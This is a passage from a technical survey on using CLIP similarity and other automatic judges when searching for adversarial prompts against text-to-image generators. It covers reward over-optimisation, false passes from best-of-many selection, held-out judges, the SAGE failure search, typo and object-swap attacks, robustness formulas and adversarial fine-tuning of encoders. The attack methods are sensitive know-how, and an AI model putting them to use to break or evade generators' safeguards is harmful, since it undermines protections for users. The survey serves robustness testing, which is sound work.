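This literature, including *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), usually calls over-optimisation "reward hacking". *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as scores rising while people find the pictures worse. A tester therefore needs something besides the score to detect it.

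In *FASTER*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to add sunglasses to a portrait. Maximising the CLIP similarity between the picture and the request raised it from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. They then used a different guide, based on how the generator's own predictions differ between a description of the original picture and a description of the target. This produced visible sunglasses with a similarity of only 0.271. Any threshold between 0.271 and 0.356 would have accepted the picture without sunglasses and rejected the one with them.

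This is only one portrait, and the averages for the same task are more encouraging. Over 300 edits, their method reached a mean CLIP similarity of 0.354, compared with 0.265 for the next best method, ITOC. Results were mixed on two measures that the search hadn't used. ImageReward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer, also gave the method's edits the highest score, but HPSv2, another model of this type, gave them a slightly lower score than ITOC's (0.2533 against 0.2573).

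The strength of the optimisation also matters. When Zhou and colleagues optimised for ImageReward, the strongest setting raised that score hardly more than moderate settings did, while HPSv2, CLIP similarity and an automatic aesthetic score all got worse with more rounds of optimisation. They averaged only three pictures for this test, but *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, with HPSv2 and ImageReward falling steadily as an unconstrained search raised the aesthetic score.

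The best counter-example is from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method adjusts the generator's noise predictions to raise a chosen score, then pulls them part of the way back towards what the generator would have predicted, and it does both steps ten times. In one experiment the score was CLIP similarity, and they checked the results with VQAScore, which uses a question-answering model to estimate how likely the picture is to show the text. They also tried generating ten pictures and keeping the one with the highest CLIP similarity. The CLIP values below look like cosines multiplied by 100.

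| Generator | Method | CLIP similarity | VQAScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 28.98 | 70.36 | 23.48 |
| | Best of ten | 32.71 | 79.47 | 24.67 |
| | Optimised | 44.56 | 83.14 | 24.89 |
| SDXL | None | 30.78 | 82.60 | 28.19 |
| | Best of ten | 33.29 | 85.40 | 28.31 |
| | Optimised | 44.46 | 87.33 | 28.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 29.46 | 83.94 | 29.71 |
| | Best of ten | 32.04 | 87.35 | 30.05 |
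| | Optimised | 45.62 | 88.60 | 29.66 |

VQAScore rose on all three generators, which is evidence that raising CLIP similarity made the pictures fit their prompts better. HPSv2 moved little, as one would expect if the pictures fitted the text better without becoming more attractive.

But most of the rise in CLIP similarity brought little benefit. Keeping the best of ten pictures achieved 59% to 73% of optimisation's gain in VQAScore with only 16% to 24% of its gain in CLIP similarity. The two methods raise the score in different ways, so this comparison can't show exactly how much benefit each further rise in CLIP similarity brings. Still, the optimised pictures average about 0.45, while a good match normally scores about 0.3, and much of that excess probably has nothing to do with content. All of this evidence also comes from automatic scores, because human raters judged only pictures from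 the main experiments, which optimised HPSv2.

Pulling the predictions back towards the generator's own seems important. In the experiments that optimised HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching this step off raised HPSv2 from 40.75 to 44.49 but made the results clearly worse on two other measures: VQAScore fell from 79.20 to 71.42, and FID, measured against real photographs, rose from 131 to 236. A prompt search has some of this protection because it leaves the generator unmodified, but nothing keeps the prompts normal unless the search uses a language model or something similar.

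A larger rise in CLIP similarity doesn't reliably mean a larger improvement in the picture. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) searched for better starting noise using four scores at once, none of them plain CLIP similarity. For prompts about relations other than position, such as who is doing what, average CLIP similarity on SD-Turbo rose only from 0.310 to 0.337. In a separate test with fewer prompts, people's ratings in that category rose from 0.59 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the sunglasses example, CLIP similarity rose by much more, 0.13, but the edit failed completely.

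### What picking the best of 500 does to a score

A search can also mislead without exploiting any particular weakness, simply because it picks winners from a large number of candidates. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of pictures that don't show the target, and a search tries 500 candidates that all fail. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 0.993$$

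or about 99.3%. On average, five would pass. A tester who reports the best candidate would almost certainly report a success where there was none, using a judge that is right 99% of the time on such pictures.

False passes are still a problem when some candidates really succeed. Suppose 10 of the 500 candidates produce the target and the judge passes 80% of them. Then 8 real successes pass along with about 5 false ones, so about 38% of the passes are wrong.

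A stricter threshold would take a lot of work to check and would make the judge reject more real successes. To bring the chance of any false pass down to 5%, the error rate per candidate would have to be about 0.01%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 labelled pictures without the target, with no errors on any of them. Retesting the few candidates that passed is much less work.

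The candidates in a real search aren't independent. Many share most of their tokens and tend to pass or fail together, so 500 candidates are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. But a search also keeps whatever scored well and tries variations of it, so one error may lead it to more of the same kind. The 99.3% is best seen as the effect of chance alone, before the search gets any better at finding the judge's errors.

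Picking the highest-scoring prompt also tends to overstate its quality when each score depends on a random picture. Suppose 500 prompts all have a true average similarity of 0.24, and each is scored on one picture. If the starting noise makes the scores vary normally around that average with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of the 500 will typically be about three standard deviations above it, or 0.30. The prompt with that score looks like a good match, but its next picture will most likely score around 0.24.

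New pictures from fresh seeds (different starting noise) correct this kind of luck, but not an error that the judge makes every time. If a prompt makes the generator write "teapot" on a sign in every picture, CLIP may score all of them highly, however many seeds the tester tries. To catch that error, the tester needs a judge with different weaknesses.

### Choosing a held-out judge

A held-out judge scores the final pictures but is not used in the search. A second CLIP model can serve as one, but Buchnick and colleagues' experiment suggested that it may be too similar to the first to reveal a problem.

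Kasaei and colleagues compared 12 automatic scores with people's ratings of generated pictures in T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts covering categories such as attributes, positions and numbers. In each category, they ranked the scores by how well they agreed with people's ratings. CLIPScore was never among the top scores, and no score was best in every category. Scores based on question answering were strong on complex prompts. HPS and ImageReward, which are trained on people's preferences, did about as well. Scores computed from the picture alone agreed poorly with people's ratings.

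These rankings come from ordinary pictures. A judge that agrees with people on those may do worse on pictures that a search has selected for high scores. Preference models have the further problem that they mix content with attractiveness. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), one prompt described only a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. A generator trained to maximise HPSv3, a preference model, added a person and still got a high HPSv3 score. The paper's method scores pictures against written criteria, which makes such failures easier to see.

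| Judge | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Object classifier or detector | Whether an object is present; a detector can also count and locate it | Unusual styles and small disturbances can fool it |
| Question-answering score | Whether a picture fits a specific statement, including attributes and relations | It may see the picture through a CLIP-style encoder |
| Vision-language model | Several written criteria, with reasons | Its answers depend on the instructions and sometimes on the order of the options |
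| People | Whether the target is visible to the people the test is meant to represent | Cost, and disagreement if the question is vague |

The question-answering model in the second row may miss the same details as CLIP. Williams and colleagues mention that BLIP-2, for example, has a CLIP-style image encoder. If the encoder doesn't capture a detail, the language model on top of it can't report it. A tester should look up which encoder a question-answering model uses before counting it as an independent check.

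Vision-language models can agree well with people on a suitable task. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method for optimising noise with an earlier one, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), on pictures of animals. Both methods tried to raise an automatic aesthetic score, and DNO raised it further, but one of its pictures no longer showed the requested fly. Despite DNO's higher scores, GPT-4o, an older vision-language model, preferred the new method's picture in 80.0% of comparisons, and 100 people preferred it in 80.3%. These similar rates don't show that GPT-4o and the people agreed on each pair, and the task was to compare two pictures, not to decide whether one shows the target.

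Human ratings can also mix fit to the prompt with visual quality. Zhang and colleagues asked two annotators to rate both together on a scale from 1 to 5, and told them to give a 2 or 3 to a picture with high quality but poor fit. A beautiful picture without a teapot can therefore get the same score as a mediocre one with a teapot. A tester should ask "Does this picture show a teapot?" and ask about quality separately, if at all.

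A second judge helps mostly when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 1% of failed candidates. If their errors are independent, both pass only 0.01% of failed candidates, and the chance that at least one of 500 gets past both is about 5%. But if 30% of the failed candidates that one judge wrongly passes also get past the other, both pass 0.3%, and the chance is still 78%.

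### How SAGE avoided finding failures of the judge

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system that looks for cases in which a generator leaves out the main object of a simple prompt, such as "A photo of a cat". It searches over words, starting noise and freely chosen token vectors, and uses image classifiers to check whether the object is there. At first, most of the "failures" it found were errors by the classifiers rather than the generator, because the pictures did show the object and the classifiers had failed to recognise it.

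They responded by combining three models: a Vision Transformer classifier, the object detector Detectron2, and DAT, then the best model on a benchmark of corrupted photographs. The combination still made mistakes when a picture's style changed drastically, and it was still sensitive to adversarial noise. This may be because all three were trained on photographs. Such models tend to rely on texture, and a cat painted in thick brushstrokes keeps its outline but loses the texture of its fur.

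SAGE therefore includes one more classifier, trained on edge maps, which are line drawings that a standard algorithm produces by tracing the sharp boundaries in a picture. Edge maps contain almost no colour or texture, so this classifier has to rely on shape. SAGE adds up the probabilities that all the models assign to the object, and the search tries to minimise the total. The search can succeed only if every model, including the one trained on edge maps, assigns the object a low probability.

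Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the edge classifier in 40 searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with people checking the results. The number of searches that found a real failure of the generator rose from 13 (32.5%) without the classifier to 31 (77.5%) with it, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck.

Three people checked the pictures from the main experiments, which covered 20 kinds of object. The table shows how often searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded according to the automatic judge and the people.

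| Search | According to the automatic judge | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise, standard gradient method | 64.3% | 12.5% |
| Starting noise, SAGE | 100% | 80.7% |
| Ordinary words, SAGE | 55.3% | 59.8% |

Most of the successes counted automatically for the standard method were false. SAGE did far better, but about a fifth of its successes in the starting noise were still errors by the automatic judge, despite an ensemble built to prevent them. With ordinary words, the judge instead missed failures that people found, possibly because people checked whether the picture matched the whole prompt, while the judge checked only for the main object.

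A targeted search needs to replace the total in this design with the lowest probability. SAGE looks for pictures that lack an object, and the total is low only if every model gives the object a low probability. A tester who wants a picture of a teapot looks for a high total, which is possible even if one model gives a low probability. For example, probabilities of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 3.0 out of 4. The 0.1 might come from the edge classifier, because the picture has a teapot's colours and texture but not its shape. Using the lowest probability would reject this picture.

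SAGE also found a case in which CLIP similarity was low for a prompt that worked. Adding one freely chosen token vector to "A photo of a cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a car every time. Yet the text embedding of the altered prompt had a similarity of 0.742 to the original prompt and only 0.546 to "A photo of a car". A search that compared texts would probably have discarded this candidate. Nobody can type such a vector as a prompt, but the result is a reason to check some low-scoring candidates as well as the highest-scoring ones.

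### A check with fresh seeds

The following procedure tests whether a higher search score went with more pictures of the target.

1. Before the search, write down the question for the judges ("Does this picture show a teapot?"), the number of test pictures per prompt and the success rate that will count as a success.
2. During the search, record how many candidates it scores and save the best prompt so far at regular intervals, including early ones.
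3. Afterwards, choose the prompts to test. Take the top few, the saved earlier ones and some random candidates with low and middling scores. Add the original prompt and a plain prompt for the target.
4. Generate new pictures from every prompt, using seeds that played no part in the search. Use the same seeds for all the prompts, so that no prompt benefits from easier starting noise.
5. Have a held-out judge of a different type label all the pictures.
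6. Have at least two people label a random sample without seeing the prompts or scores. Include pictures that the automatic judge rejected, or its missed successes will go unnoticed.
7. For each prompt, compare the share of pictures that show the target with the prompt's search score.

The plain original prompt gives a baseline for the searched prompt, and the plain target prompt gives a realistic upper reference. If the original prompt already produces a teapot in 5% of pictures, a searched prompt that produces one in 8% is only a small improvement.

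Twenty new pictures per prompt are enough to identify a prompt that won the search by chance. If a prompt never produces the target and the judge wrongly passes 1% of its pictures independently, the chance that 3 or more out of 20 pass is about one in a thousand. Measuring a success rate precisely takes more pictures. With 14 successes out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, and with 70 out of 100 it runs from about 60% to 78%. Liu and colleagues generated 100 random pictures for each prompt they found. They counted a search over ordinary words as successful if more than 10% of the pictures failed, and a search over token vectors as successful if more than 80% did. The same number of successful prompts can therefore reflect very different success rates, depending on the limit used.

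Comparing the saved prompts also shows where the search should have stopped. If the share of pictures with the target rises with the score up to 0.32 and then falls, the later prompts are over-optimised, and an earlier one is the better result. Kasaei and colleagues saw a mild version of this when searching over starting noise. Alignment improved for about 50 rounds, then levelled off and declined slightly in some categories. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* notes that stopping early limits the damage without removing its cause.

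If the tester uses the held-out judge to choose the stopping point, by taking the best-scoring of 30 saved prompts for example, the judge's score for that prompt is inflated in the same way as the search score was, though less. The tester should then measure the final success rate on another set of new seeds, preferably with people as the judges.

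## Using the score in robustness tests of image generators

A robustness test measures how easily a change in the prompt makes a generator draw something other than what the prompt asks for. Testers can use CLIP similarity to rank candidate prompts during the search, to score the finished picture and so judge whether an attack succeeded, and to measure how far the altered prompt's meaning is from the original's.

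An altered prompt tests robustness only if a person would still read it as the same request. If someone types "a teapto" and the generator draws a boat, the generator has failed, but if a changed letter turns "a boat" into "a boot" and the generator draws a boot, it has done what the prompt asked. Research on evading safety filters uses the same score to check that the intended meaning survived.

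### Why one encoder shouldn't do all three jobs

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran an untargeted search against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The search could change up to a fixed number of characters in a prompt, and it picked the version whose embedding was least similar to the original's. If such a search finds a version with a similarity of 0.6, the score could mean that a small edit did damage by moving the embedding a long way. It could also mean that the edit changed the prompt's meaning, in which case the generator should produce a different picture. The score can't show which happened, because the search chose the prompt for its low score.

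A targeted search has a similar problem. Suppose it raises the similarity between prompt and target text from 0.4 to 0.8, and the tester counts anything above 0.7 as a success. The success rate then measures only how well the search maximises its own score, because it doesn't depend on the images the generator produces.

Scoring the pictures helps if the tester compares them with the original prompt. If the text encoder wrongly places "a teapto" near "a boat", the generator produces a picture of a boat, which may then score well against the altered prompt because the score uses the same encoder.

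Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for prompts using only the generator's own text encoder (for SDXL, the average over both encoders), then used a different CLIP model to score the images against the original captions. They limited the number of changed characters and restricted the edits in other ways to preserve the meaning, so they didn't need CLIP to check that. A second CLIP model is still a weaker check than a different type of judge.

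### Typing errors

*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) tested mistakes people really make, such as typos, lookalike characters and phonetic spellings. One CLIP model guided the search for harmful mistakes, and a second scored the results. Each prompt produced 15 images. People judged whether the attack had succeeded, and the paper also reports scores for the unaltered prompts.

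That is a fairly good design, though 15 pictures give only a rough success rate for a single prompt.

A search also looks for the most damaging mistake, which may be very different from a typical one. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) did not search for the worst case but applied a range of edits meant to preserve each prompt's structure and meaning. Eight generators had average scores between 32 and 34 on a 100-point scale before the edits, and these averages changed by between −1.37 and +0.19. Most of these generators were newer than those in the attack studies, which may partly explain why their scores changed so little. But average scores can also stay steady when a generator handles nearly every mistake well and only a few ruin the picture.

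*ProTIP* proposes a measure that separates these cases. It criticises yes-or-no and worst-case tests of robustness because they can't measure how robust a generator is in general once someone has found one prompt that breaks it. It instead defines robustness as a probability and estimates it with statistical guarantees. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible one-letter mistakes, of which 3 break the picture in one generator and 300 in another. A good worst-case search would succeed against both, but a random mistake is a hundred times more likely to break the picture in the second.

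### Swapping one object for another

Shahgir and colleagues added a short string of tokens to a prompt to try to make Stable Diffusion 2.1 depict a target sentence that differed from the original in one noun. For each of 100 hand-made sentence pairs, they ran the search ten times and generated five pictures from each resulting prompt. A prompt counted as a success if InstructBLIP classified at least three of its five pictures as matching the target sentence. Of the 1,000 prompts, 26.4% succeeded. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, made automatically from photograph captions, the rate was 18.9%.

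The majority rule limits the harm from the judge's mistakes. InstructBLIP's overall rate of disagreement with people was 14%. If it wrongly passed pictures without the target at that rate, and its errors were independent, a string that never produced the target would get at least three passes out of five only about 2% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because pictures from the same prompt tend to look alike and lead the judge to the same mistake.

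CLIP did worse as a judge, even though Shahgir and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on the human labels. They counted a picture as a match if its similarity to the target sentence was above 0.9966 and its similarity to the original sentence was below 0.0034. Plain cosine similarities don't reach such values, so these are presumably shares from a softmax over the two sentences. With CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, the picture's cosine similarity to the target sentence would have to exceed its similarity to the original by about 0.057.

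The 26.4% is the share of search runs that succeeded. Someone who can run the search ten times per pair needs only one success, and if every run had the same independent chance, the search would succeed at least once for about 95% of pairs. The true share is lower because every run failed for some pairs, and success depended heavily on the direction of the swap.

| Original object or place | Target | Success rate | Success rate in the opposite direction |
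|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Turtle | 90% | 0% |
| Horse | Swan | 90% | 0% |
| Plane | Hot air balloon | 80% | 0% |
| Forest | Shopping mall | 70% | 0% |
| Human | Robot | 60% | 0% |
| Man | Woman | 70% | 50% |
| Dragon | Knight | 0% | 0% |

Shahgir and colleagues picked out these examples, and each is based on ten runs per direction. Still, chance would not easily produce 9 out of 10 in one direction and 0 out of 10 in the other. The confidence intervals are about 60% to 98% for the first result and 0% to 28% for the second.

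They first suspected that natural-sounding targets would be easier to reach, but how natural a language model found the target sentence had almost no relation to success (a correlation of 0.05). A better predictor was what the generator tends to draw when nobody names an object. They replaced the noun with a filler token, as in "a ___ swimming in a lake", and compared the embedding of this blank prompt with those of the two full sentences. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time when the target was closer to the blank prompt and 12% of the time when the original was. (Their printed formula subtracts cosine similarities, which would reverse the sign, but the text describes a difference in distance, and only that reading fits the explanation.)

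The other predictor was how reliably the generator draws the target when prompted for it directly. When the plain target prompt worked at least 90% of the time and the target was closer to the blank prompt, 60% of attacks on the hand-made pairs succeeded. When neither condition held, 5% succeeded. On the larger set, the corresponding rates were 35% and 9%.

A simpler reason for part of the asymmetry may be that the search tends to use the target word. The six strings that Shahgir and colleagues print beside a list of asymmetric pairs all contain the target's name, part of it or a near-synonym, so the generator received a prompt that named both objects. The swap rates may then largely reflect which of two named objects it is more likely to draw, such as a robot rather than a human, whichever one the sentence starts with. That would be a real bias in the generator, but many of these prompts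 wouldn't count as adversarial, since they name the target.

Their baseline without an attack, 64 pictures per plain sentence, gives a realistic ceiling. It doesn't give a floor, which would be how often pictures from the original prompt pass as the target anyway. That must almost never happen with a horse and a swan, but the automatic set included pairs like "Herd of zebras" and "Images of zebras", where an unaltered prompt would often count as a successful attack.

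### Success rates that can't be compared

Other attacks have far higher success rates. *Gradient-based Automatic Attack of Text-to-Image Model* reports 91.1% for short prompts and 81.2% for long ones, without changing the word for the subject. But the attack was untargeted, so it only had to make the named subject disappear from the image.

*RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of attacks on a range of current generators. The most effective attacks succeeded over 60% of the time on most of the generators tested. This figure comes without a definition of success, the number of pictures per prompt or the rate for unaltered prompts, and each of these could change it a lot. It therefore doesn't show that attacks have become more than twice as good since the object swaps, or that newer generators are weaker.

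The definition of success alone can change the measured success rate. For example, if a prompt produces the wrong thing in 40% of its pictures and is tested on five, its chance of counting as a success is 92% when one wrong picture is enough, 32% when most must be wrong and 1% when all five must be. The rates for the "most effective attacks" also overstate what a randomly chosen attack would achieve, because those attacks were selected as the best of several.

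Glentis and colleagues also assembled 1,439 strong prompts that cause misaligned or targeted pictures across many systems. Testers can use this set to test different generators on identical prompts. But because the researchers kept prompts that work, a high success rate on the systems used for selection partly reflects that choice. The set is more informative on a generator that came out later. A tester should report misaligned pictures (wrong in any way) separately from targeted ones.

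### Is the text encoder to blame?

Researchers disagree about whether such failures come from the text encoder or from the rest of the generator. The answer affects whether a better encoder would help and what CLIP similarity can predict, since a score computed from prompts alone can only detect problems in the encoder.

Attacks that use only the encoder show that its weaknesses are enough to make image generators fail. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* describes an early experiment in which Zhuang and colleagues changed five characters of a prompt and got very different pictures from Stable Diffusion, which they attributed to the encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues followed the same approach and also found that pictures stayed closer to the captions when they used a more robust encoder.

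A search that only looks at the text encoder can only find failures that start there. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, says that attack-based research on robustness had focused exclusively on the text encoder. "Exclusively" slightly overstates this, because the survey itself describes SAGE, a system that also searched over starting noise. Those noise searches are the clearest evidence that failures can also start outside the encoder. The prompt stayed the same, and so did the encoder's output, but some starting noise made the object vanish, so the encoder can't explain the difference between those pictures and the successful ones.

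Other evidence for this side is weaker. The typing-error study argues that its attack misleads the denoising process as well as the encoder, but the argument depends on comparing two slopes, and the paper is inconsistent about which is larger. *Gradient-based Automatic Attack of Text-to-Image Model* found four patterns behind its successes, including one that points to the image side (differences in how fast subjects take shape during generation) and one that points to the text side (words with several meanings). In the object swaps, distance from the blank prompt depends only on the encoder, and its correlation of −0.39 with success accounts for about 15% of the variation between pairs. Some of the remaining 85% is noise from having only ten runs per pair, but other causes could explain much of it.

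The most interesting recent result concerns what generators take from their encoders in the first place. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, removed the context from each token's vector. Normally the vector for "red" in "a red cube" also carries information about the cube. They replaced it with the average of the vectors that "red" gets in many unrelated sentences, which washes out everything except the word itself. They made three versions:

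- a bag of tokens, which averages over any sentence containing the token;
- a bag of words, which keeps the pieces of a split word together, so that "housework" and "workhouse" differ;
- a bag of position-tagged words, which also averages only over sentences where the word stands in the same place.

Spingarn and colleagues fed these vectors to Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein, and used a vision-language model to compare the pictures with ordinary ones. For many simple prompts, the bag of tokens was enough. With position-tagged words, the pictures were about as good as the ordinary ones even on prompts about counting, colours and spatial relations. The generators distinguished "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box", although no vector contained information about the other words in the prompt. They conclude that the image model infers the sentence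 structure itself.

If this holds, both camps are probably right, but about different failures. A typing error changes which word the encoder recognises, and these generators rely on the encoder for word identity. When a picture puts the wrong box on top, the failure is more likely in the image model. A search could also move CLIP's summary vector by changing context that the generator mostly doesn't use. However, Spingarn and colleagues used ordinary prompts and three transformer-based generators, so the result may not carry over to odd strings of fragments or to the older U-Net generators in most attack studies.

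### Generators that no longer use CLIP

The attacks described in most detail above targeted versions of Stable Diffusion that process the prompt only with CLIP-type encoders. Newer open generators have moved away from that design.

| Generator | Text encoders | What comes from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5-XXL and two CLIP-type encoders | Token vectors and summary vectors |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | T5-XXL and CLIP ViT-L/14 | The summary vector only |
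| FLUX.2 Klein | Qwen3, a language model | Nothing |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model | Nothing |

FLUX.1 receives only a summary from CLIP, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives only CLIP's token vectors. According to *Generative Models*, CLIP gives both FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 a coarse summary of the prompt, and T5 provides the detail. A search that changes only the CLIP embedding therefore does not control the more detailed description from T5.

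Language models and vision-language models have now replaced both in several systems. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this as a general trend among recent generators. The team's own model accepts prompts of about 1,000 tokens, compared with CLIP's 77. The field hasn't settled on one replacement, though. In *i1* (2026), an open recipe for building a generator, two sizes of Qwen3-VL did worse than encoders from the T5Gemma family. There seems to be no public description of the current text encoders in the generators that OpenAI and Google sell, so a tester can't assume that these generators use CLIP at all.

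A tester who computes embeddings with these newer encoders has to reproduce how the generator uses them. The earlier Qwen-Image put a fixed instruction before every prompt, asking the encoder to describe colours, shapes, quantities and so on, and then discarded the instruction's vectors. The prompt's vectors still depend on the instruction, because the encoder computes each token's vector from everything before it, so running the encoder on the bare prompt would give different vectors.

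It is mostly unknown whether prompts found with CLIP work on generators that don't use it. The strong prompts in RT2I-Bench work across many systems, so some transfer between generators occurs. Shahgir and colleagues leave open whether the asymmetry they found exists outside Stable Diffusion. The answer probably depends on why a prompt works. A string that contains the word "robot" should have some effect on any generator that has learned the word. A string of fragments that happens to push CLIP's summary vector in the right direction is much less likely to work elsewhere, particularly since other encoders split text differently. T5's vocabulary, for example, breaks up about 32% of the words in a standard set of photograph captions.

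CLIP can also influence a generator that never runs it. Qwen Team filtered its generator's training data by removing pictures that had low CLIP similarity to their captions. The generator might therefore have been trained on fewer examples of whatever CLIP gives low scores. No one seems to have tested whether this gives the generator any of CLIP's blind spots.

### A robustness formula and its hidden zero

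Some tests report how much the score falls instead of a success rate. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* uses

$$R=\left(1-\frac{|s_{\text{orig}}-s_{\text{pert}}|}{s_{\text{orig}}}\right)\times 100\%$$

where $s_{\text{orig}}$ is the CLIPScore for the original prompt and $s_{\text{pert}}$ the one for the disturbed prompt. A higher value means a steadier generator, although one sentence in the paper has it the wrong way round.

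If the cosine falls from 0.30 to 0.24, the formula gives $1-0.06/0.30$, or 80%. But this treats zero as the score of a useless picture, and unrelated pictures score well above zero. If they average 0.15 with the same text, the usable range runs only from 0.15 to 0.30. Writing $s_0$ for the score of unrelated pictures, the share of that range that remains is

$$R'=\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-s_0}{s_{\text{orig}}-s_0}=\frac{0.24-0.15}{0.30-0.15}=60\%$$

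A generator that drew only unrelated pictures after every disturbance would be 50% robust by the published formula and 0% by the corrected one. The corrected result is sensitive to $s_0$, the score for unrelated pictures. Setting $s_0$ to 0.20 would lower that result from 60% to 40%. A tester can measure $s_0$ without generating more pictures by scoring each text against pictures made for other prompts.

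Even the corrected figure doesn't show what went wrong. An average of 0.24 could mean that every picture got somewhat worse, or that 60% still score 0.30 and 40% are complete misses at 0.15. Distinguishing these cases requires a success rate or a plot of the individual scores.

The absolute value in the formula causes a different problem. The published robustness scores of the eight generators lie between 92.98% and 94.77%. FLUX-1.1-Pro's average score fell from 32.05 to 32.00, which should give a robustness score of 99.8%, but the paper reports 94.73%. The paper presumably applies the formula to each prompt and then averages the results. Every difference then counts as a loss, whether the score fell or rose, so random variation adds up instead of cancelling out.

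A little random variation is enough to produce such figures. If the scores of pictures from the same prompt are normally distributed around 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.015, the scores of two such pictures differ by about 0.017 on average, or 5%. A generator unaffected by the disturbance would then score about 95%. All eight generators are within about two points of that, so the ranking may mostly reflect how much each generator's pictures vary. The paper interprets the slightly higher scores of DALL-E 3 and CogView-3-Plus after the disturbance as a sign of resilience, but rises of 0.19 and 0.09 could easily be noise too. One can check this by generating a second set of pictures from the unaltered prompts with new seeds and applying the same formula to them.

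### Judging a reported success rate

Someone who reads that an attack succeeded 60% of the time should look for the answers to these questions before comparing it with anything.

1. Did the attack have to produce a particular target, or was any wrong picture enough?
2. Which model guided the search, which decided success, and how did the test check that the altered prompt still means the same to a reader? If one encoder did all of this, the rate measures the search.
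3. Did the prompts contain the target word or a synonym? If so, how high is the rate without them?
4. How many pictures did each prompt get, did their seeds play a part in the search, and how many had to show the failure?
5. How often does the unaltered prompt fail, and how often does a plain request for the target work?
6. How much damage do random edits of the same size do? Without this comparison, the search may get credit for what any typing error would have done.
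7. What is the rate a share of: search runs, prompts or pictures? Did the test allow several attempts and count the best?
8. Did the attack run on the generator it was tuned for? *MMDT* (2025), a benchmark for multimodal models, reports success on the stand-in generators used for the search separately from the accuracy of the generators under test. If 80% of prompts work on the stand-in and 30% of those also work on the target, the rate on the target is 24%.
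9. Did people check a random sample, including pictures that the automatic judge counted as failed attacks?
10. Which version of the generator did the test use, and which text encoders does it have? A result from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1 is weak evidence about a generator that reads its prompts through a language model.

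## Making encoders and tests harder to mislead

Changing a few characters or pixels can move a CLIP embedding a long way. Adversarial fine-tuning reduces this effect by training an encoder further on inputs altered to mislead it. Fine-tuning the image encoder makes scores for finished pictures more reliable but doesn't change what Stable Diffusion draws, because it doesn't use that encoder. Fine-tuning the text encoder affects comparisons between prompts, and also affects the pictures if the generator uses the fine-tuned version.

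### Hardening the image encoder

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method called FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings). It trains the image encoder to give an altered picture nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. For a picture $x$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|E_I(z)-E_I^{0}(x)\big\|^2$$

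Here $E_I^0$ is the original encoder, $E_I$ the one being trained, $z$ an altered picture and $\varepsilon$ the most that any pixel value may change. Each training step uses ten small gradient steps to search for the alteration that moves the embedding furthest, then adjusts the encoder to bring that embedding back. Training took two passes over ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

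FARE needs no labels or captions. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match altered ImageNet pictures with the texts for their labels, but this training does nothing to preserve similarities to other texts. The table shows average accuracy on 13 image datasets other than ImageNet. Pixel changes are given on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Image encoder | Unaltered pictures | Changes of up to 2 | Changes of up to 4 |
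|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained with changes of up to 2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained with changes of up to 2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained with changes of up to 4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained with changes of up to 4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Image changes too small to see reduced standard CLIP's accuracy to zero. FARE prevented much of this damage, but its stronger version lost 12 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The loss was far larger for some kinds of picture, such as satellite images, where accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. A tester should therefore check that a hardened encoder still recognises the target before relying on its scores.

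The tester also has to set the threshold again. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if fine-tuning moves a picture's embedding by a distance $d$, and the original embedding has length $L$, the picture's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most $2d/L$. A shift of 5% of $L$ could change the cosine by up to 0.10, which is a lot when a good match scores only about 0.3.

### Hardening the text encoder

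Abad Rocamora and colleagues did the same for text with a method called LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning). The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. For a caption $S$, LEAF minimises

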